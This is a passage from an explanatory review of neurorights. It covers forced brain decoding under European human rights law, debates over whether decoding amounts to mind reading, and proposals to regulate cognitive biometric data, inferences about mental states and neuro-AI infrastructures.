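The right to private life gives the suspect more certain but weaker protection. Ligthart and colleagues found no European judgment on forced brain-reading, so they reasoned from cases about fingerprints and DNA. The European Court treats taking either without consent as an interference with private life, because both contain unique information about an identifiable person. Brain recordings probably contain such information too, and they may also disclose mental states. The police order would therefore interfere with her rights under Article 8.

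To justify the interference, the state would need a clear and accessible law that permits such orders, a legitimate aim, and proof that the order was necessary and proportionate to that aim. A parliament could pass such a law, and solving a robbery is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about proportionality.

The DNA cases offer her limited reassurance. The Court accepts that a cell sample holds sensitive information about a person's health and relatives, most of which the police will never use. Yet it has repeatedly allowed compulsory sampling. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that some forced brain-reading could be lawful in Europe, and they think this needs political discussion.

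The result would depend partly on how much a test collects. One kind of EEG test measures the P300, a brain response that indicates whether a person recognises something, such as a knife. It can reveal little else. An fMRI scan for the same purpose records activity across the whole brain and might disclose a medical condition. A headset that prints open-ended sentences is harder to justify than the knife test, because its output isn't confined to the robbery and could include the suspect's thoughts about an illness or an affair. Errors would also count against the police at this stage, because a decoder that often prints false sentences does little to solve crimes and is hard to call necessary.

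A new right to mental privacy might not change the outcome. Ienca and Andorno's version also allows governments to interfere for good reason, so a judge would have to weigh much the same considerations. This supports Bublitz's complaint that it is hard to name a case that judges would decide differently under the proposed rights. The complaint does not apply to an absolute ban on forced brain scans, which would protect the suspect whatever the government's reasons.

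### Bodily and mental integrity

Article 3 of the EU Charter gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The European Court has recognised both as part of private life. If officers hold the suspect down to fit the headset, they interfere with her body, and an order to accept an implant would be much more serious.

The right to mental integrity helps her less if it protects only against altering or harming the mind, because the headset only records. But the scope of the right is unsettled. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) distinguishes three general understandings of it and notes that human rights lawyers have given it little attention. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee has described integrity as including control over one's mental state and related personal data. A court that accepted that description could apply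 the right to a device that only records.

### Testimony or physical evidence

Under the ICCPR, nobody facing a criminal charge may be compelled to testify against himself or confess guilt. The ECHR has no such clause, but the European Court treats the protection as part of the right to a fair trial in Article 6. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom*, it held that the protection does not cover material that "has an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as breath, blood, urine and tissue for DNA tests. Police can therefore take a suspect's blood by force and use it against him.

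The headset case has features of both physical evidence and a confession. The voltages on the suspect's scalp are physical and, like her blood, exist whether or not she wants them to. The printed sentence looks like a confession because it states what she did.

The Court's decisions do not draw the line clearly. On the interpretation that Ligthart and colleagues find sensible, the right protects a suspect when the police need her cooperation to get the evidence, because they can then get it only by overcoming her will. Memory tests usually need cooperation, since the person has to watch the pictures, may have to press buttons, and must not sabotage the recording. A scan of the brain's anatomy does not, and in theory doctors could perform one under general anaesthetic. On this interpretation, the right would apply to a decoder that works only when the suspect silently repeats words.

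Under this interpretation, if engineers built a decoder that worked on an unwilling person, the suspect would lose the protection just when the technology became most intrusive. A court could avoid this by considering what the material conveys. A decoded sentence about her past conduct would then count as testimony, however the police obtained it.

The language model complicates that classification. If the recording supported "I threw the bag" and the model added "in the river" because the phrase was likely, those three words are closer to an expert's guess about a measurement. They are neither her testimony nor physical evidence from her body, and a court would need to know how often such guesses are wrong.

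Under Article 6, the right also does not normally protect witnesses, prisoners whose parole board orders a brain-based risk assessment, or offenders who must take a lie-detection test on probation. They would have to rely on the right to private life and, if courts read it broadly, freedom of thought. Freedom of expression might also help, since ICCPR Article 19 includes a freedom not to express one's opinions, but lawyers have barely explored what that means for brain recordings.

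### Objections to new rights

The best-known objection to adding new rights is rights inflation. Human rights override ordinary political decisions. Bublitz calls them "hard currency" in political struggles and fears that a longer list would devalue them. He cites philosophers such as James Griffin in support, but gives no case in which adding a right weakened an older one.

Ienca and Andorno reply with Nickel's test and a second one, from the international lawyer Philip Alston. Under Alston's test, a new right should express a fundamentally important value, matter across different value systems, be consistent with existing rights without merely repeating them, be able to win very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Ienca and Andorno believe that their four rights pass. Bublitz believes that none of the proposed neurorights does, but he applied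 the test to Yuste's five rights, and some of his harshest verdicts concern free will, fair access to augmentation and algorithmic bias, which are not on Ienca and Andorno's list.

Bublitz also objects to vague terms. On their website, the campaigners promised people "ultimate control" over their decisions, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has that. The campaigners also said the right to personal identity was needed because technology could blur the line between a person's consciousness and outside inputs. Bublitz asks whether this right would forbid people from merging with machines even if they wanted to, which would make it a duty rather than a right. *What a NeuroRights legislation should not look like* (2025) finds similar problems in a model law from the Latin American Parliament, a regional assembly. The model law treats "neuro-rights" and "brain rights"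 as the same thing, although rights belong to the person, not the brain.

Defenders of new rights can answer that old rights are vague too. "Thought" has no legal definition, and the European Court says that "private life" cannot have an exhaustive one. Bublitz accepts some uncertainty at the edges of any human right and objects only when its core is unclear. A right to free will does poorly by that standard, but he concedes that a right to mental privacy is precise enough to support claims in real cases.

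Bublitz objects that a right to mental privacy would duplicate the general right to privacy. A famous American article of 1890 already described privacy as covering a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". Nobody proposes a separate human right to privacy in the bedroom, and Bublitz sees no reason to treat the mind differently. If European data protection law misses some brain data, legislators can add "neurodata" to its list of sensitive categories. Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024), in *Neurorights in the Constitution*, report that critics made the same objection in Chile before it amended its constitution. At meetings with politicians, which Ruiz and his co-authors also attended, these critics pointed out that the constitution already protected privacy.

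Ienca and Andorno answer the charge of duplication by arguing that brain information is special because it is hard to separate from its source. Ligthart and colleagues doubt this, arguing that a brain state can be distinguished from information about it. They also argue that genetic information seems to raise the same problem, yet courts handle it under ordinary privacy law. They add that a separate right could make the law inconsistent, with one standard for brain tests and another for equally revealing DNA tests.

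Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, offer a more practical reply based on Brazil. They accept that Brazilian law already gives the mind some protection, but argue that judges would have to work out its limits case by case, usually after the harm has happened. Until then, officials have little basis for preventive action and the rules are unclear. Brazil's data protection law, for instance, doesn't list neural data as sensitive. Even if a court added them, the law would still let organisations process them without consent for purposes such as public policy and fraud prevention. This is a good argument for detailed legislation but a weaker one for a new human right, because a parliament can pass such a law under existing rights.

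The last objection is that demanding new rights implies that the present ones fall short, as the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre warns in JMIR's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (2025). If the suspect's country were still debating a right to mental privacy, a prosecutor could argue that even supporters of the right think she doesn't have it yet.

Careful drafting can reduce this risk, since a new text can state that it clarifies existing protection. Data protection provides a precedent. The EU Charter covers it in a separate article from private life, but the European Court still protects personal data under the private-life article of the ECHR. But some campaigners do say that present law falls short. According to JMIR, the Neurorights Foundation examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that they protect brain data insufficiently. Alegre's warning applies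 directly to that claim.

New rights could also be too restrictive. Bublitz points out that every right imposes duties and takes choices away from elected governments. Strict control of brain data could obstruct medical research, and Ruiz and colleagues say that overprotective legislation has already damaged research in Chile. These risks are a reason to write exceptions carefully, but exceptions are harder to correct in a constitution than in a statute.

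### Specifying old rights

A third view, between the two camps, is that neurorights specify existing rights for new circumstances. Moreira and Vilaça report that some scholars understand them this way, as "reconceptualized human rights". On this view, "mental privacy" means what the right to privacy requires when someone records a brain. The UN disability convention similarly spells out what integrity and equality require for people with disabilities, who already had human rights before the convention, though governments often ignored those rights.

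This view answers the objection that new rights would duplicate existing ones, because a specification is supposed to repeat the old right and add detail. It also removes much of the disagreement. Ligthart and colleagues, who call a new right "at best superfluous", want courts and legislators to work out how existing rights apply to each technology and purpose. Both Ienca and Genser's group have moved towards interpreting existing rights. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, also takes a middle position, arguing that the main problem is too few ways to enforce fundamental rights, not too few rights.

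There is still disagreement about who should specify what existing rights cover, and how soon. Bublitz guessed in 2022 that widespread human rights problems were about ten years away, which would leave time for scholars and courts to work slowly. Shaheed was more concerned, and reported that the experts he consulted broadly agreed that legal frameworks were unprepared. He asked the UN human rights system to adopt a general comment on freedom of thought, which could clarify whether forced decoding counts as compelling a person to reveal their thoughts even when the output is wrong. National legislators could decide whether police may ever order a suspect to wear a headset, for which crimes, and what must happen to the recording afterwards.

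## The case that brain decoding is not mind reading

Advocates of new rights and many of their opponents agree that decoders may come to expose people's thoughts, and that the law must therefore decide who may use them. Some philosophers and neuroscientists dispute this. They argue that a decoder predicts facts about a person's mind from physical measurements, that this is different from reading the mind, and that campaigners who confuse the two ask for the wrong protection. Stephen Rainey, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has argued this in two papers, one about language models and one about what thoughts are.

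### Labels for brain states

In *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, Rainey (2024) examines an fMRI decoder that Jerry Tang and colleagues published in 2023. Seven people listened to podcast stories in a scanner while the researchers learned how each person's brain responded to language. To decode new stories, the decoder used beam search with a GPT-style language model that Tang's group had fine-tuned on over 200 million words of Reddit comments and 240 other stories from the same podcasts. People who read only the decoded text could answer 9 of 16 questions about the original story.

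Tang's group wrote that it had decoded the "meaning" of what participants heard and imagined, though it did not claim to have read minds. Rainey thinks even the claim about meaning goes too far. In his account, the system attaches labels to brain states. It learns which words go with which brain responses, then produces those words when similar responses occur. He compares this to teaching someone the Dutch word "konijn" by pointing at a rabbit. Pointing works well enough for rabbits, but only because both people already understand a good deal about the scene, and it cannot convey everything a word means.

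His example is Clark Kent, who is secretly Superman. The two names refer to the same man, but they are not interchangeable, because people know different things about each. Suppose a participant looks at Clark Kent and the decoder prints "I see Superman". Whether that captures her thought depends on whether she knows the secret, and the decoder has only a statistical link between her response to a man in glasses and texts about such a man. That fairly describes a decoder trained on stories and pictures. But the example does not show that the information is missing from her brain. Knowing the secret presumably changes her brain in some way, so a decoder built to detect that knowledge might succeed.

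Rainey also argues that thoughts are connected by reasons, while a language model connects words by how often they occur together. In one test story, the narrator was crying and had no shoes or wallet, but was okay because of having cigarettes. The decoded version had someone crying in a car with no purse and no money for petrol. It kept the distress and the missing belongings, but left out the cigarettes and the reason they mattered. Rainey adds that podcasts share an editorial style, which makes their wording easier to predict, and that readers are generous when judging whether a decoded version matches the original. They would probably also have accepted "I lost all my things, I was upset, but I felt all right" as a match.

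But a machine can reveal a secret without understanding reasons, just as a photocopier can copy a diary for someone else to read without understanding it. Rainey's argument about where the words come from is stronger. If "crying" and "no money" appear together in the output only because they often appear together on Reddit, the reader learns nothing about the participant from the pairing.

### Thoughts and their surroundings

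Rainey's *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* makes a broader argument that would apply even to a decoder with no language model and a perfect signal. The argument relies on externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In Rainey's version, another planet is exactly like Earth, except that the yellow metal its people call "gold" is a chemically different substance. A woman on Earth and her exact double on the other planet each look at a ring and think "this is gold". Their brains are in the same state, so a perfect scanner would make identical recordings of them. But the woman on Earth is thinking about gold, while her double is thinking about the other metal, because that is the one she and everyone around her have always dealt with.

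Other externalists argue that things outside the brain can be part of thinking itself, as well as helping to determine what thoughts are about. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that when someone relies on a notebook the way others rely on memory, the notebook is part of the system that remembers. A brain scan would miss whatever is in the notebook.

Rainey uses these ideas against the usual case for neurorights, which he illustrates with a 2023 interview with Yuste and Genser in *The Atlantic* about the right not to have one's mind read. Proponents of that case claim that machines can read minds, infer that privacy and personal identity face a new threat, and conclude that people need new rights. Rainey rejects the first claim. If the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the skull, a device that records only the brain cannot read it off like words on a page. The device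 supports "mental state prediction", which he considers closer to data science than to telepathy. He concludes that neurotechnology does not, strictly speaking, infringe mental privacy in a new way. He argues that externalism is plausible enough to cast doubt on talk of mind reading, but does not try to prove it.

That may show that a brain recording is incomplete, but incomplete information can still be private. The words in a diary also get their meaning from the writer's world, yet a stranger who reads the diary invades her privacy, and usually knows enough about that world to understand it. Police, employers and app companies likewise know a great deal about the people they might scan, and they can safely assume that a suspect thinking about gold means the gold found on Earth. Externalism counts against the claim that brain activity alone fixes what someone is thinking, but it leaves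 open whether brain activity combined with ordinary background knowledge could reveal a secret.

The argument matters more in practice when the missing context is what is in dispute. If a decoder prints "the gun", an examiner cannot tell from the words whether the person is thinking of a gun she fired, a gun in a film or the gun in a photograph she has just been shown. Rainey similarly argues that even if a picture decoded from the brain is accurate, someone must still establish how it is connected to what it seems to show.

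He still thinks there is a serious harm. An organisation that relies on such predictions may stop asking people what they think and treat them as streams of data. It then overlooks their subjectivity, meaning their own perspective on their experiences, judgements and decisions. He proposes regulating brain data and scrutinising the uses most likely to cause this harm. He accepts that neurorights could also protect people from it, but says that defending them as protection against mind reading would not adequately justify them.

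This criticism is strongest against headlines that portray brain decoding as telepathy. It is weaker against Ienca and Andorno, who base their case for mental privacy on accurate inference.

### How common the claim is

In *Mind-reading in AI and neurotechnology*, Gilbert and Russo (2024) used interpretive content analysis, which means reading texts and classifying what they assert, to find out how often academics talk of mind reading. Up to 91% of the 1,017 academic articles they examined suggested that mind reading is possible through "brain reading", Gilbert and Russo's term for combined applications of AI and neurotechnology. The articles often discussed mental privacy, mental freedom and personhood as ethical concerns.

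The 91% combines the 46% of articles that claimed mind-reading is already possible with the 45% that expected it in the future, according to a summary of Gilbert and Russo on the website Ethical Psychology. The researchers also found that academics use "mind-reading" imprecisely and inconsistently, which makes any total hard to interpret. The 91% can include articles that use the term for telling faces from houses as well as articles that use it for eavesdropping on silent thought, though only the latter is far beyond current technology. *The role of fMRI in the mind decoding process in adults* (2025), a systematic review, even counts brain-computer interfaces as a form of mind-reading.

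Gilbert and Russo accuse AI ethics of hype as well, and single out neurorights. They object to demands for new human rights based on a fictional prospect of AI mind reading. Their criticism applies to Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's overstated claim about consumer devices and "inner language", but not to every argument for stronger protection. Genser's group found gaps in companies' privacy policies that are a problem for customers whether or not anyone can decode their thoughts.

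Exaggeration could also lead to bad law. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) warns that misinformation about mind reading may prompt premature regulation and stifle useful research. It considers involuntary decoding implausible at present but treats privacy as a central concern, partly because an earlier experiment decoded the content of dreams, which sleepers may not remember. Rainey warns that confusion about the technology can produce complacency as easily as overreaction.

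### If all mind reading is inference

People have never had direct access to each other's minds. A woman who gets a curt reply from a friend infers that he is annoyed, and psychologists call this skill "mindreading". Rainey lists three accounts of how it works, taken from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. People may apply a rough theory of how minds work, assume that others are rational and figure out what they would think, or imagine themselves in the other person's place. If all of these count as mind reading, it seems arbitrary to exclude a decoder just because it relies on inference.

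Rainey replies that a decoder with a language model comes closest to assuming that the other person is rational, but that its output is coherent because of the training text, not because of the person. His earlier paper also argues that even reliable guesses would not amount to mind reading for practical purposes, because people can change their minds for reasons, while brain states change through physical processes.

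The distinction between brain decoding and mind reading concerns how the result is produced, and it matters much less to the person whose brain is recorded. An employer who correctly predicts from a brain recording that a worker plans to resign has learned the same fact as an employer who overheard her say so.

Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, define mind reading as discerning mental content by predicting some feature of an experiment, such as which picture the participant saw. To count as mind reading, the prediction must not rely on words or other agreed symbols that the participant deliberately produces during the test, and the program that makes the prediction must receive only neural data.

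A program that can tell whether someone is looking at a face or a house meets this definition, so Rathkopf and his co-authors conclude that mind reading had already been going on for twenty years. They admit that the example is underwhelming. They see no point at which decoding turns into "real" mind reading, only four ways to do it better:

- distinguishing between more possibilities
- working on people or material unlike the training data
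- detecting thoughts that the experiment did not prompt
- relying less on background knowledge

They also think decoding will always miss some thoughts. Someone looking at a chair may think "that's a chair", or may go on to think about its designer and the year it was designed. However many options an experiment can tell apart, a person can have a more detailed thought.

Rathkopf and colleagues' definition of mind reading excludes most speech implants. A paralysed man who tries to say a sentence is deliberately producing words, so a device that decodes the attempt helps him communicate. For the same reason, they exclude a system in which a patient answers yes or no by raising or lowering his brain activity. On this view, "mind reading" is the wrong name for the main medical use of decoders, though the reason differs from Rainey's.

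Rainey cites the same definition to support his own position. He argues that a decoder with a language model fails the second restriction because it draws on a body of text as well as neural data. But the restriction covers what the program receives during the test, and Rathkopf and colleagues say that training data do not count as background knowledge. They also discuss a decoder for film scenes that used a dictionary-like database to avoid rating "station wagon" as more probable than "car". They treat its reliance on the database as a weakness but do not disqualify it.

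They would probably treat a strong language prior in the same way. They compare heavy reliance on background knowledge to a psychic's trick of asking a client about someone with a very common local name. The client may well know such a person, but the psychic has not learned that from the client's mind. A decoder does much the same when it prints a likely sentence with little support from the recording.

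If mind reading is only inference, advocates of neurorights also face a difficulty. *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* (2017) argues that it is hard to define a violation of mental privacy without also condemning ordinary guesses about what others think, which hardly anyone considers wrong. One possible answer is that the wrong lies in how someone gets the evidence. A friend who sends a curt reply has chosen to send it, but a person in a scanner may be unable to choose what the recording contains, and may have been forced into the scanner. This answer supports limits on compulsory and secret scanning but does not make every inference from brain data a violation.

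### Predictions that others believe

A decoder's output can harm someone if others believe it, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a psychiatric patient is about to go home when a decoder prints "I will stop taking the pills", and the staff believe it and keep her in hospital. If she did have that thought, they have exposed something she wanted to keep to herself, and if she didn't, she has lost her freedom because of a decoding error.

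The two harms call for different protection. A person whose real thought is exposed needs limits on who may obtain and use it, while a person who has a false thought attributed to her needs a way to challenge the output. Such a challenge is difficult because a patient who did plan to stop taking her pills might deny it in the same words as one who did not. Proof that decoders cannot read minds would therefore not remove the danger, since an inaccurate decoder attributes more false thoughts to people than an accurate one. Calling the decoder a mind reader also gives staff a reason to believe it over the patient.

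Rainey recognises this danger and warns about misuse in law and psychiatry, where "hidden thoughts" are of particular interest. He wants researchers to state clearly that the output is a fallible prediction. In his later paper, misinterpretation becomes his main concern.

Reconstructed images could mislead people in the same way. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct images that people hold in their minds. A system may fall back on a typical example of a category, such as a generic face, which a viewer could mistake for what the person remembered. The best results in the review, 78.3% and 83.2%, came from tests with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%. The participants also cooperated, imagined what the researchers had specified and repeated the task several times. The review concludes that such reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent.

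People may be harmed even if nobody decodes their thoughts. In *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020) discuss the worry that people whose thoughts can be read would lose the freedom to think things over in private. People can lose that freedom just by believing that their thoughts can be read. An employee who thinks her headset picks up her opinions has a reason to censor them, even if it measures only drowsiness.

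Externalism makes it harder to defend people's own accounts of their thoughts, because it implies that they can be wrong about what they believe. Rainey gives the example of Donald, who believes that he has gout but not arthritis. He is mistaken, because gout is a form of arthritis. In a community that used "arthritis" only for other inflamed joints, the same brain state would have accompanied a true belief. Donald's mistake gives a hospital no reason to trust a decoder over a patient's denial, even if the hospital argues that people don't fully know their own minds. Donald doesn't know how other people use a word, and a recording of his brain would not supply that knowledge.

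Rainey proposes controls on brain data, which would prevent some of these false attributions. They would not help a patient whose hospital drew the same wrong conclusion from her phone use. This is one reason some scholars would rather regulate inferences about the mind, whatever data they come from.

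## The case for regulating inferences and systems, not brain signals

A law that covers only brain recordings gives a patient little protection if a hospital can draw the same wrong conclusion from her phone. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, who are among the best-known advocates of protecting the mind, consider the neural data laws in Chile and four US states insufficient. Those laws protect raw recordings, but companies can combine recordings with other digital data and sell what they infer, such as a person's mental health or political allegiance.

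### Cognitive biometrics

Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, propose a wider legal category, "cognitive biometric data". It includes neural data and any other data from sensors on the body that someone could process to infer mental states, including thoughts, emotions, desires and intentions.

Eye trackers in virtual-reality headsets and heart monitors in watches collect what UNESCO, according to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), calls "indirect neural data". Magee and colleagues cite studies that used EEG, eye movements or heart rate to predict sexual orientation, personality traits, drug use and mental health conditions.

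Many of these inferences depend on context. A fast pulse may only mean that someone has climbed the stairs. But if a headset records that the wearer's pulse rose just as she looked at a photograph of a colleague, the headset's maker has some reason to guess that she is attracted to him. The guess may still be wrong, and it is much cruder than a decoded sentence. These sensors can compete with brain recordings at detecting stress or attraction, but not at recovering the wording of a thought.

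Magee and colleagues also read the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, fitness wearables, and virtual- or augmented-reality headsets. All the interface and wearable companies collect cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either collect it or have policies vague enough to allow it. Every brand except Magic Leap reserves the right to collect contextual data such as location, social media information and app use. Like the Neurorights Foundation's survey, this review covers what companies' policies allow, which may be more than the companies actually do.

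The paper's main legal argument is that Colorado treats similar kinds of data inconsistently. The state's legislators justified special protection for neural data by pointing out that it can reveal a person's health, emotions and mental states. Eye tracking can reveal the same things, yet Colorado treats eye-tracking data as sensitive only when a company uses it to identify someone.

Magee and colleagues want legislators to add cognitive biometrics to the "sensitive data" that many privacy laws already protect. Where no such law exists, they propose a four-part "privacy floor". Each part already applies to other kinds of data in most of the 23 jurisdictions in a survey they cite.

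| Part of the floor | Jurisdictions out of 23 | What it could mean for mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 17 | Users agree in advance and can change their minds later |
| Limits on collection and purpose | 22 | A company keeps only the result it needs, not the raw signal |
| Rights over one's data | 22 | Users can correct a false inference |
| Security | 23 | The device processes raw signals itself or encrypts them |

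The right to correct an inference would matter to the psychiatric patient whom a decoder wrongly reported as planning to stop taking her pills. She could dispute that conclusion, but nobody could usefully correct a recording of her heartbeat or brain activity. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) makes a related argument about due process, citing the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, that people need a real chance to get an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them and to challenge those decisions.

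The right to correct an inference can conflict with the limit on collection. If the company deletes the raw signal and keeps only the label "depressed", nobody can check how it reached that result. Processing the signal on the user's own device could solve this if the device keeps a copy she can show to an independent expert.

### Inferences from ordinary text

The category still leaves out a large source of information about people's minds. Magee and colleagues say companies can infer mental states from social media, but their definition covers only data from body sensors. They considered the broader term "mental data", which covers any data that can be used to infer a mental state, but preferred their own term because it gives lawmakers a clearer standard.

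Language models make this omission more serious. Suppose a worker tells a colleague on the company chat that she hasn't slept properly for three weeks, dreads Mondays and wonders whether the Leeds office is hiring. Any reader could guess that she is unhappy and may leave. With a language model, her employer could make the same guess about all 10,000 employees overnight, without data from a headset or a watch.

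How much protection she has depends on what triggers the law. The table compares three simplified rules for a case in which her employer wants to estimate her mental health.

| What triggers the rule | EEG from a headset | Heart rate from a watch | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data come from the nervous system | Covered | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| The data come from a body sensor and can support inferences about the mind | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
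| An employer is inferring a worker's mental health | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Only the rule about the employer's purpose covers all three. It is also the only one that would let the worker use a headset to track her own sleep without extra requirements.

This approach also has support in the neurotechnology industry. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in an article also called *Beyond neural data*, call for protecting people against inferences about their mental states and health, whatever technology is used. Pintarelli is a state attorney in São Paulo, and Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain-computer interfaces. Synchron has a commercial interest in rules that don't single out its products, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

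### Rules about use

José M. Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sets out the use-based position in *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (The Transmitter, 2026). He begins with a case from Chile. Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, bought an EEG headset from EMOTIV and chose the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. The company kept recordings in its cloud even after users deleted their accounts. Under its privacy policy, it could also share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that EMOTIV had violated his constitutional rights by failing to protect his brain data. Muñoz had contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

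Girardi complained about access, storage and sharing, and none of his complaints depended on anyone decoding a thought. A runner could make the same complaints about a company that held her heart data. But the case also gives some support to laws about brain data. Magee and colleagues describe EMOTIV's forced deletion of the recordings as a direct consequence of Chile's new legislation, which specifically protects brain activity.

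Muñoz is particularly concerned about basic research. Legal definitions of neural data differ between US states, which makes it harder for laboratories to collect, share and reuse recordings. He argues that rules based on use can protect both researchers and the people they study "without freezing science". Under such rules, two sleep laboratories might exchange an EEG file freely, while a company would need specific consent to train a product on it and an insurer could not use it at all.

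Research participants seem willing to accept the first of these uses. *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute* (Addis, Glube and colleagues, 2026) examined consent among 2,912 participants in 33 studies at an institute based in a geriatric hospital. Over 98% agreed to share their data for unspecified future use. They had already chosen to take part in research at a hospital, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would respond to a headset company or an employer. A use-based approach would allow for such a difference, since people may reasonably trust a laboratory with data they would refuse to give an insurer.

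Magee and colleagues' proposal could make this kind of sharing harder, because they want stronger protection for cognitive biometric data even after someone removes the names or combines many people's records. Their main target is consumer devices, but a law that applied the same requirement to laboratories would further restrict the research that Muñoz wants to protect. Muñoz and Magee's group agree that brain signals are too narrow a category, but disagree about whether the data should carry extra protection wherever they are used.

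Rules on use are harder to enforce than rules on collection. An inspector can see whether a headset contains an electrode, but an employer can run an inference privately and give another reason for dismissing someone. Rules on use also do nothing to prevent the theft of stored recordings, so limits on collection and storage would still be useful.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which inferences to regulate. People constantly guess what others think and feel, so banning all such guesses would be absurd. A narrower rule could cover automated inferences that organisations use for decisions about work, insurance, medical treatment or punishment. It would still have to address managers who read a language model's assessment and then claim to have relied on their own judgement.

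### The European Group on Ethics on "neuro-AI"

*Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, moves the focus from single inferences to whole systems. In it, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, raises concerns about what it calls advanced neuro-AI infrastructures. Organisations use these to collect, process and reuse brain data to build and run AI-powered neurotechnology. The term covers devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and user interfaces, as well as the business practices and institutions around them.

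The EGE considers data governance too narrow for these systems, partly because they may do more than record and infer. They could also adapt to a user, personalise attempts to influence her, and shape her thinking through continuous feedback. For example, a meditation app could measure a woman's brain activity, change the music to keep her listening, record her response and adjust again. She may have consented to each use of her data without knowing that the app has learned how to keep her using it.

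Deleting brain recordings would also not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them, and its owner could go on using the model on other people. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain that attackers can sometimes use a trained model to reconstruct its training data or infer sensitive facts about the people in it. They describe a shift from "data leakage" to "inference leakage", in which a system reveals more about someone than its task requires. Controlling a wheelchair, for instance, does not require a psychological profile of the user.

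The EGE compares the potential of neuro-AI infrastructures to that of generative AI such as large language models, which draw on their users' language, thoughts, emotions and preferences and also shape them. A language model learns from many people's text and then serves purposes that few of them foresaw. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe brain foundation models as general-purpose AI systems trained on large collections of brain recordings. These models could similarly reuse EEG and fMRI data that patients and volunteers once gave to clinics and laboratories.

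But text is far more plentiful than brain data. The speech decoder BIT, for example, was first trained mostly on recordings from monkeys. The EGE acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and calls for regulation proportionate to both present abilities and plausible future ones.

The comparison also weakens the EGE's case for treating neuro-AI separately. The EGE says neuro-AI systems "differ fundamentally from conventional digital systems" because they can infer hidden mental states, adapt, personalise influence and shape thinking through feedback. Chatbots and social media feeds can do versions of all four using only words and clicks. If those abilities are the danger, the rules should apply to any system that has them.

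The EGE's recommendations combine rules for data, uses and institutions. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises five:

- define and strengthen the protection of brain data, and of inferences from them, in EU data protection law
- develop brain foundation models and related infrastructures responsibly
- protect people against disproportionate control when organisations use brain data or inferences from them in consequential settings
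- build European capacity to govern these infrastructures in the public interest
- check whether existing EU rules are adequate for neuro-AI systems

So the EGE still wants stronger data protection, and its proposals centre on the brain. Its third recommendation would cover an employer who inferred depression from brain data, but apparently not one who inferred it from chat messages.

### Are brain data special?

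Supporters of extra protection for brain data can accept that other data also reveal mental states. They argue that brain data still need this protection because people produce brain signals without choosing to, cannot easily withhold them, and cannot know what future software will find in them. Other kinds of personal data share these features to different degrees.

| Claim about brain data | Genetic data | Voice | Private messages |
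|---|---|---|---|
| People produce them without choice | True | Partly true: speakers choose their words but not a tremor | Mostly false |
| People cannot easily withhold them | True, often more so | True around microphones | Partly true: the recipient keeps a copy |
| They may reveal more in future | True | True | True |

Lack of choice distinguishes brain recordings from messages, but not from DNA, which nobody chooses. Voice is partly chosen, because a caller who decides to say "I'm fine" may still sound exhausted. Brain recordings can also be partly chosen. A paralysed man who uses a speech implant deliberately produces the signals it decodes, but the implant may also record activity he did not intend to share.

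Brain data are much easier to withhold than DNA, as long as people can refuse the recording device. Recording someone's brain requires a sensor on or in their head, or a scanner, whereas people leave DNA on cups and their relatives' tests reveal part of it. But an employee whose manager requires a headset may be unable to refuse, and once it is on, she cannot choose what it records as precisely as she chooses the words of a message. Experiments are needed to show how much she can still hide from a decoder.

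Genetic data probably carry a greater long-term risk from future discoveries than brain recordings do. A person's DNA sequence changes little over a lifetime, so a discovery in 2050 could apply to a sample taken today. A brain recording captures a particular period, though it may also contain signs of a lasting trait or disease. Better software can only use what the sensor picked up. If a cheap headset didn't record the information needed to identify a sentence the wearer said silently, a future language model could generate a plausible sentence but could not recover the real one.

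Another claim, made in Mass General Brigham's *Protecting brain data*, is that brain data are often harder to de-identify than other health information. This may be because, as Sun and colleagues explain, many features of the signal come from the person's brain structure and response patterns, so deleting the name does not remove them.

The risk of identification varies a great deal with the type of data. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026), experts rated 34 types, from curated research data to summary tables, for the likelihood that someone could identify or single out a participant. The ratings suggest that between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions, given safeguards suited to the context. These are expert judgements, not the results of attempts to identify people, but they are a reason not to treat all brain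 scanner data as equally identifying.

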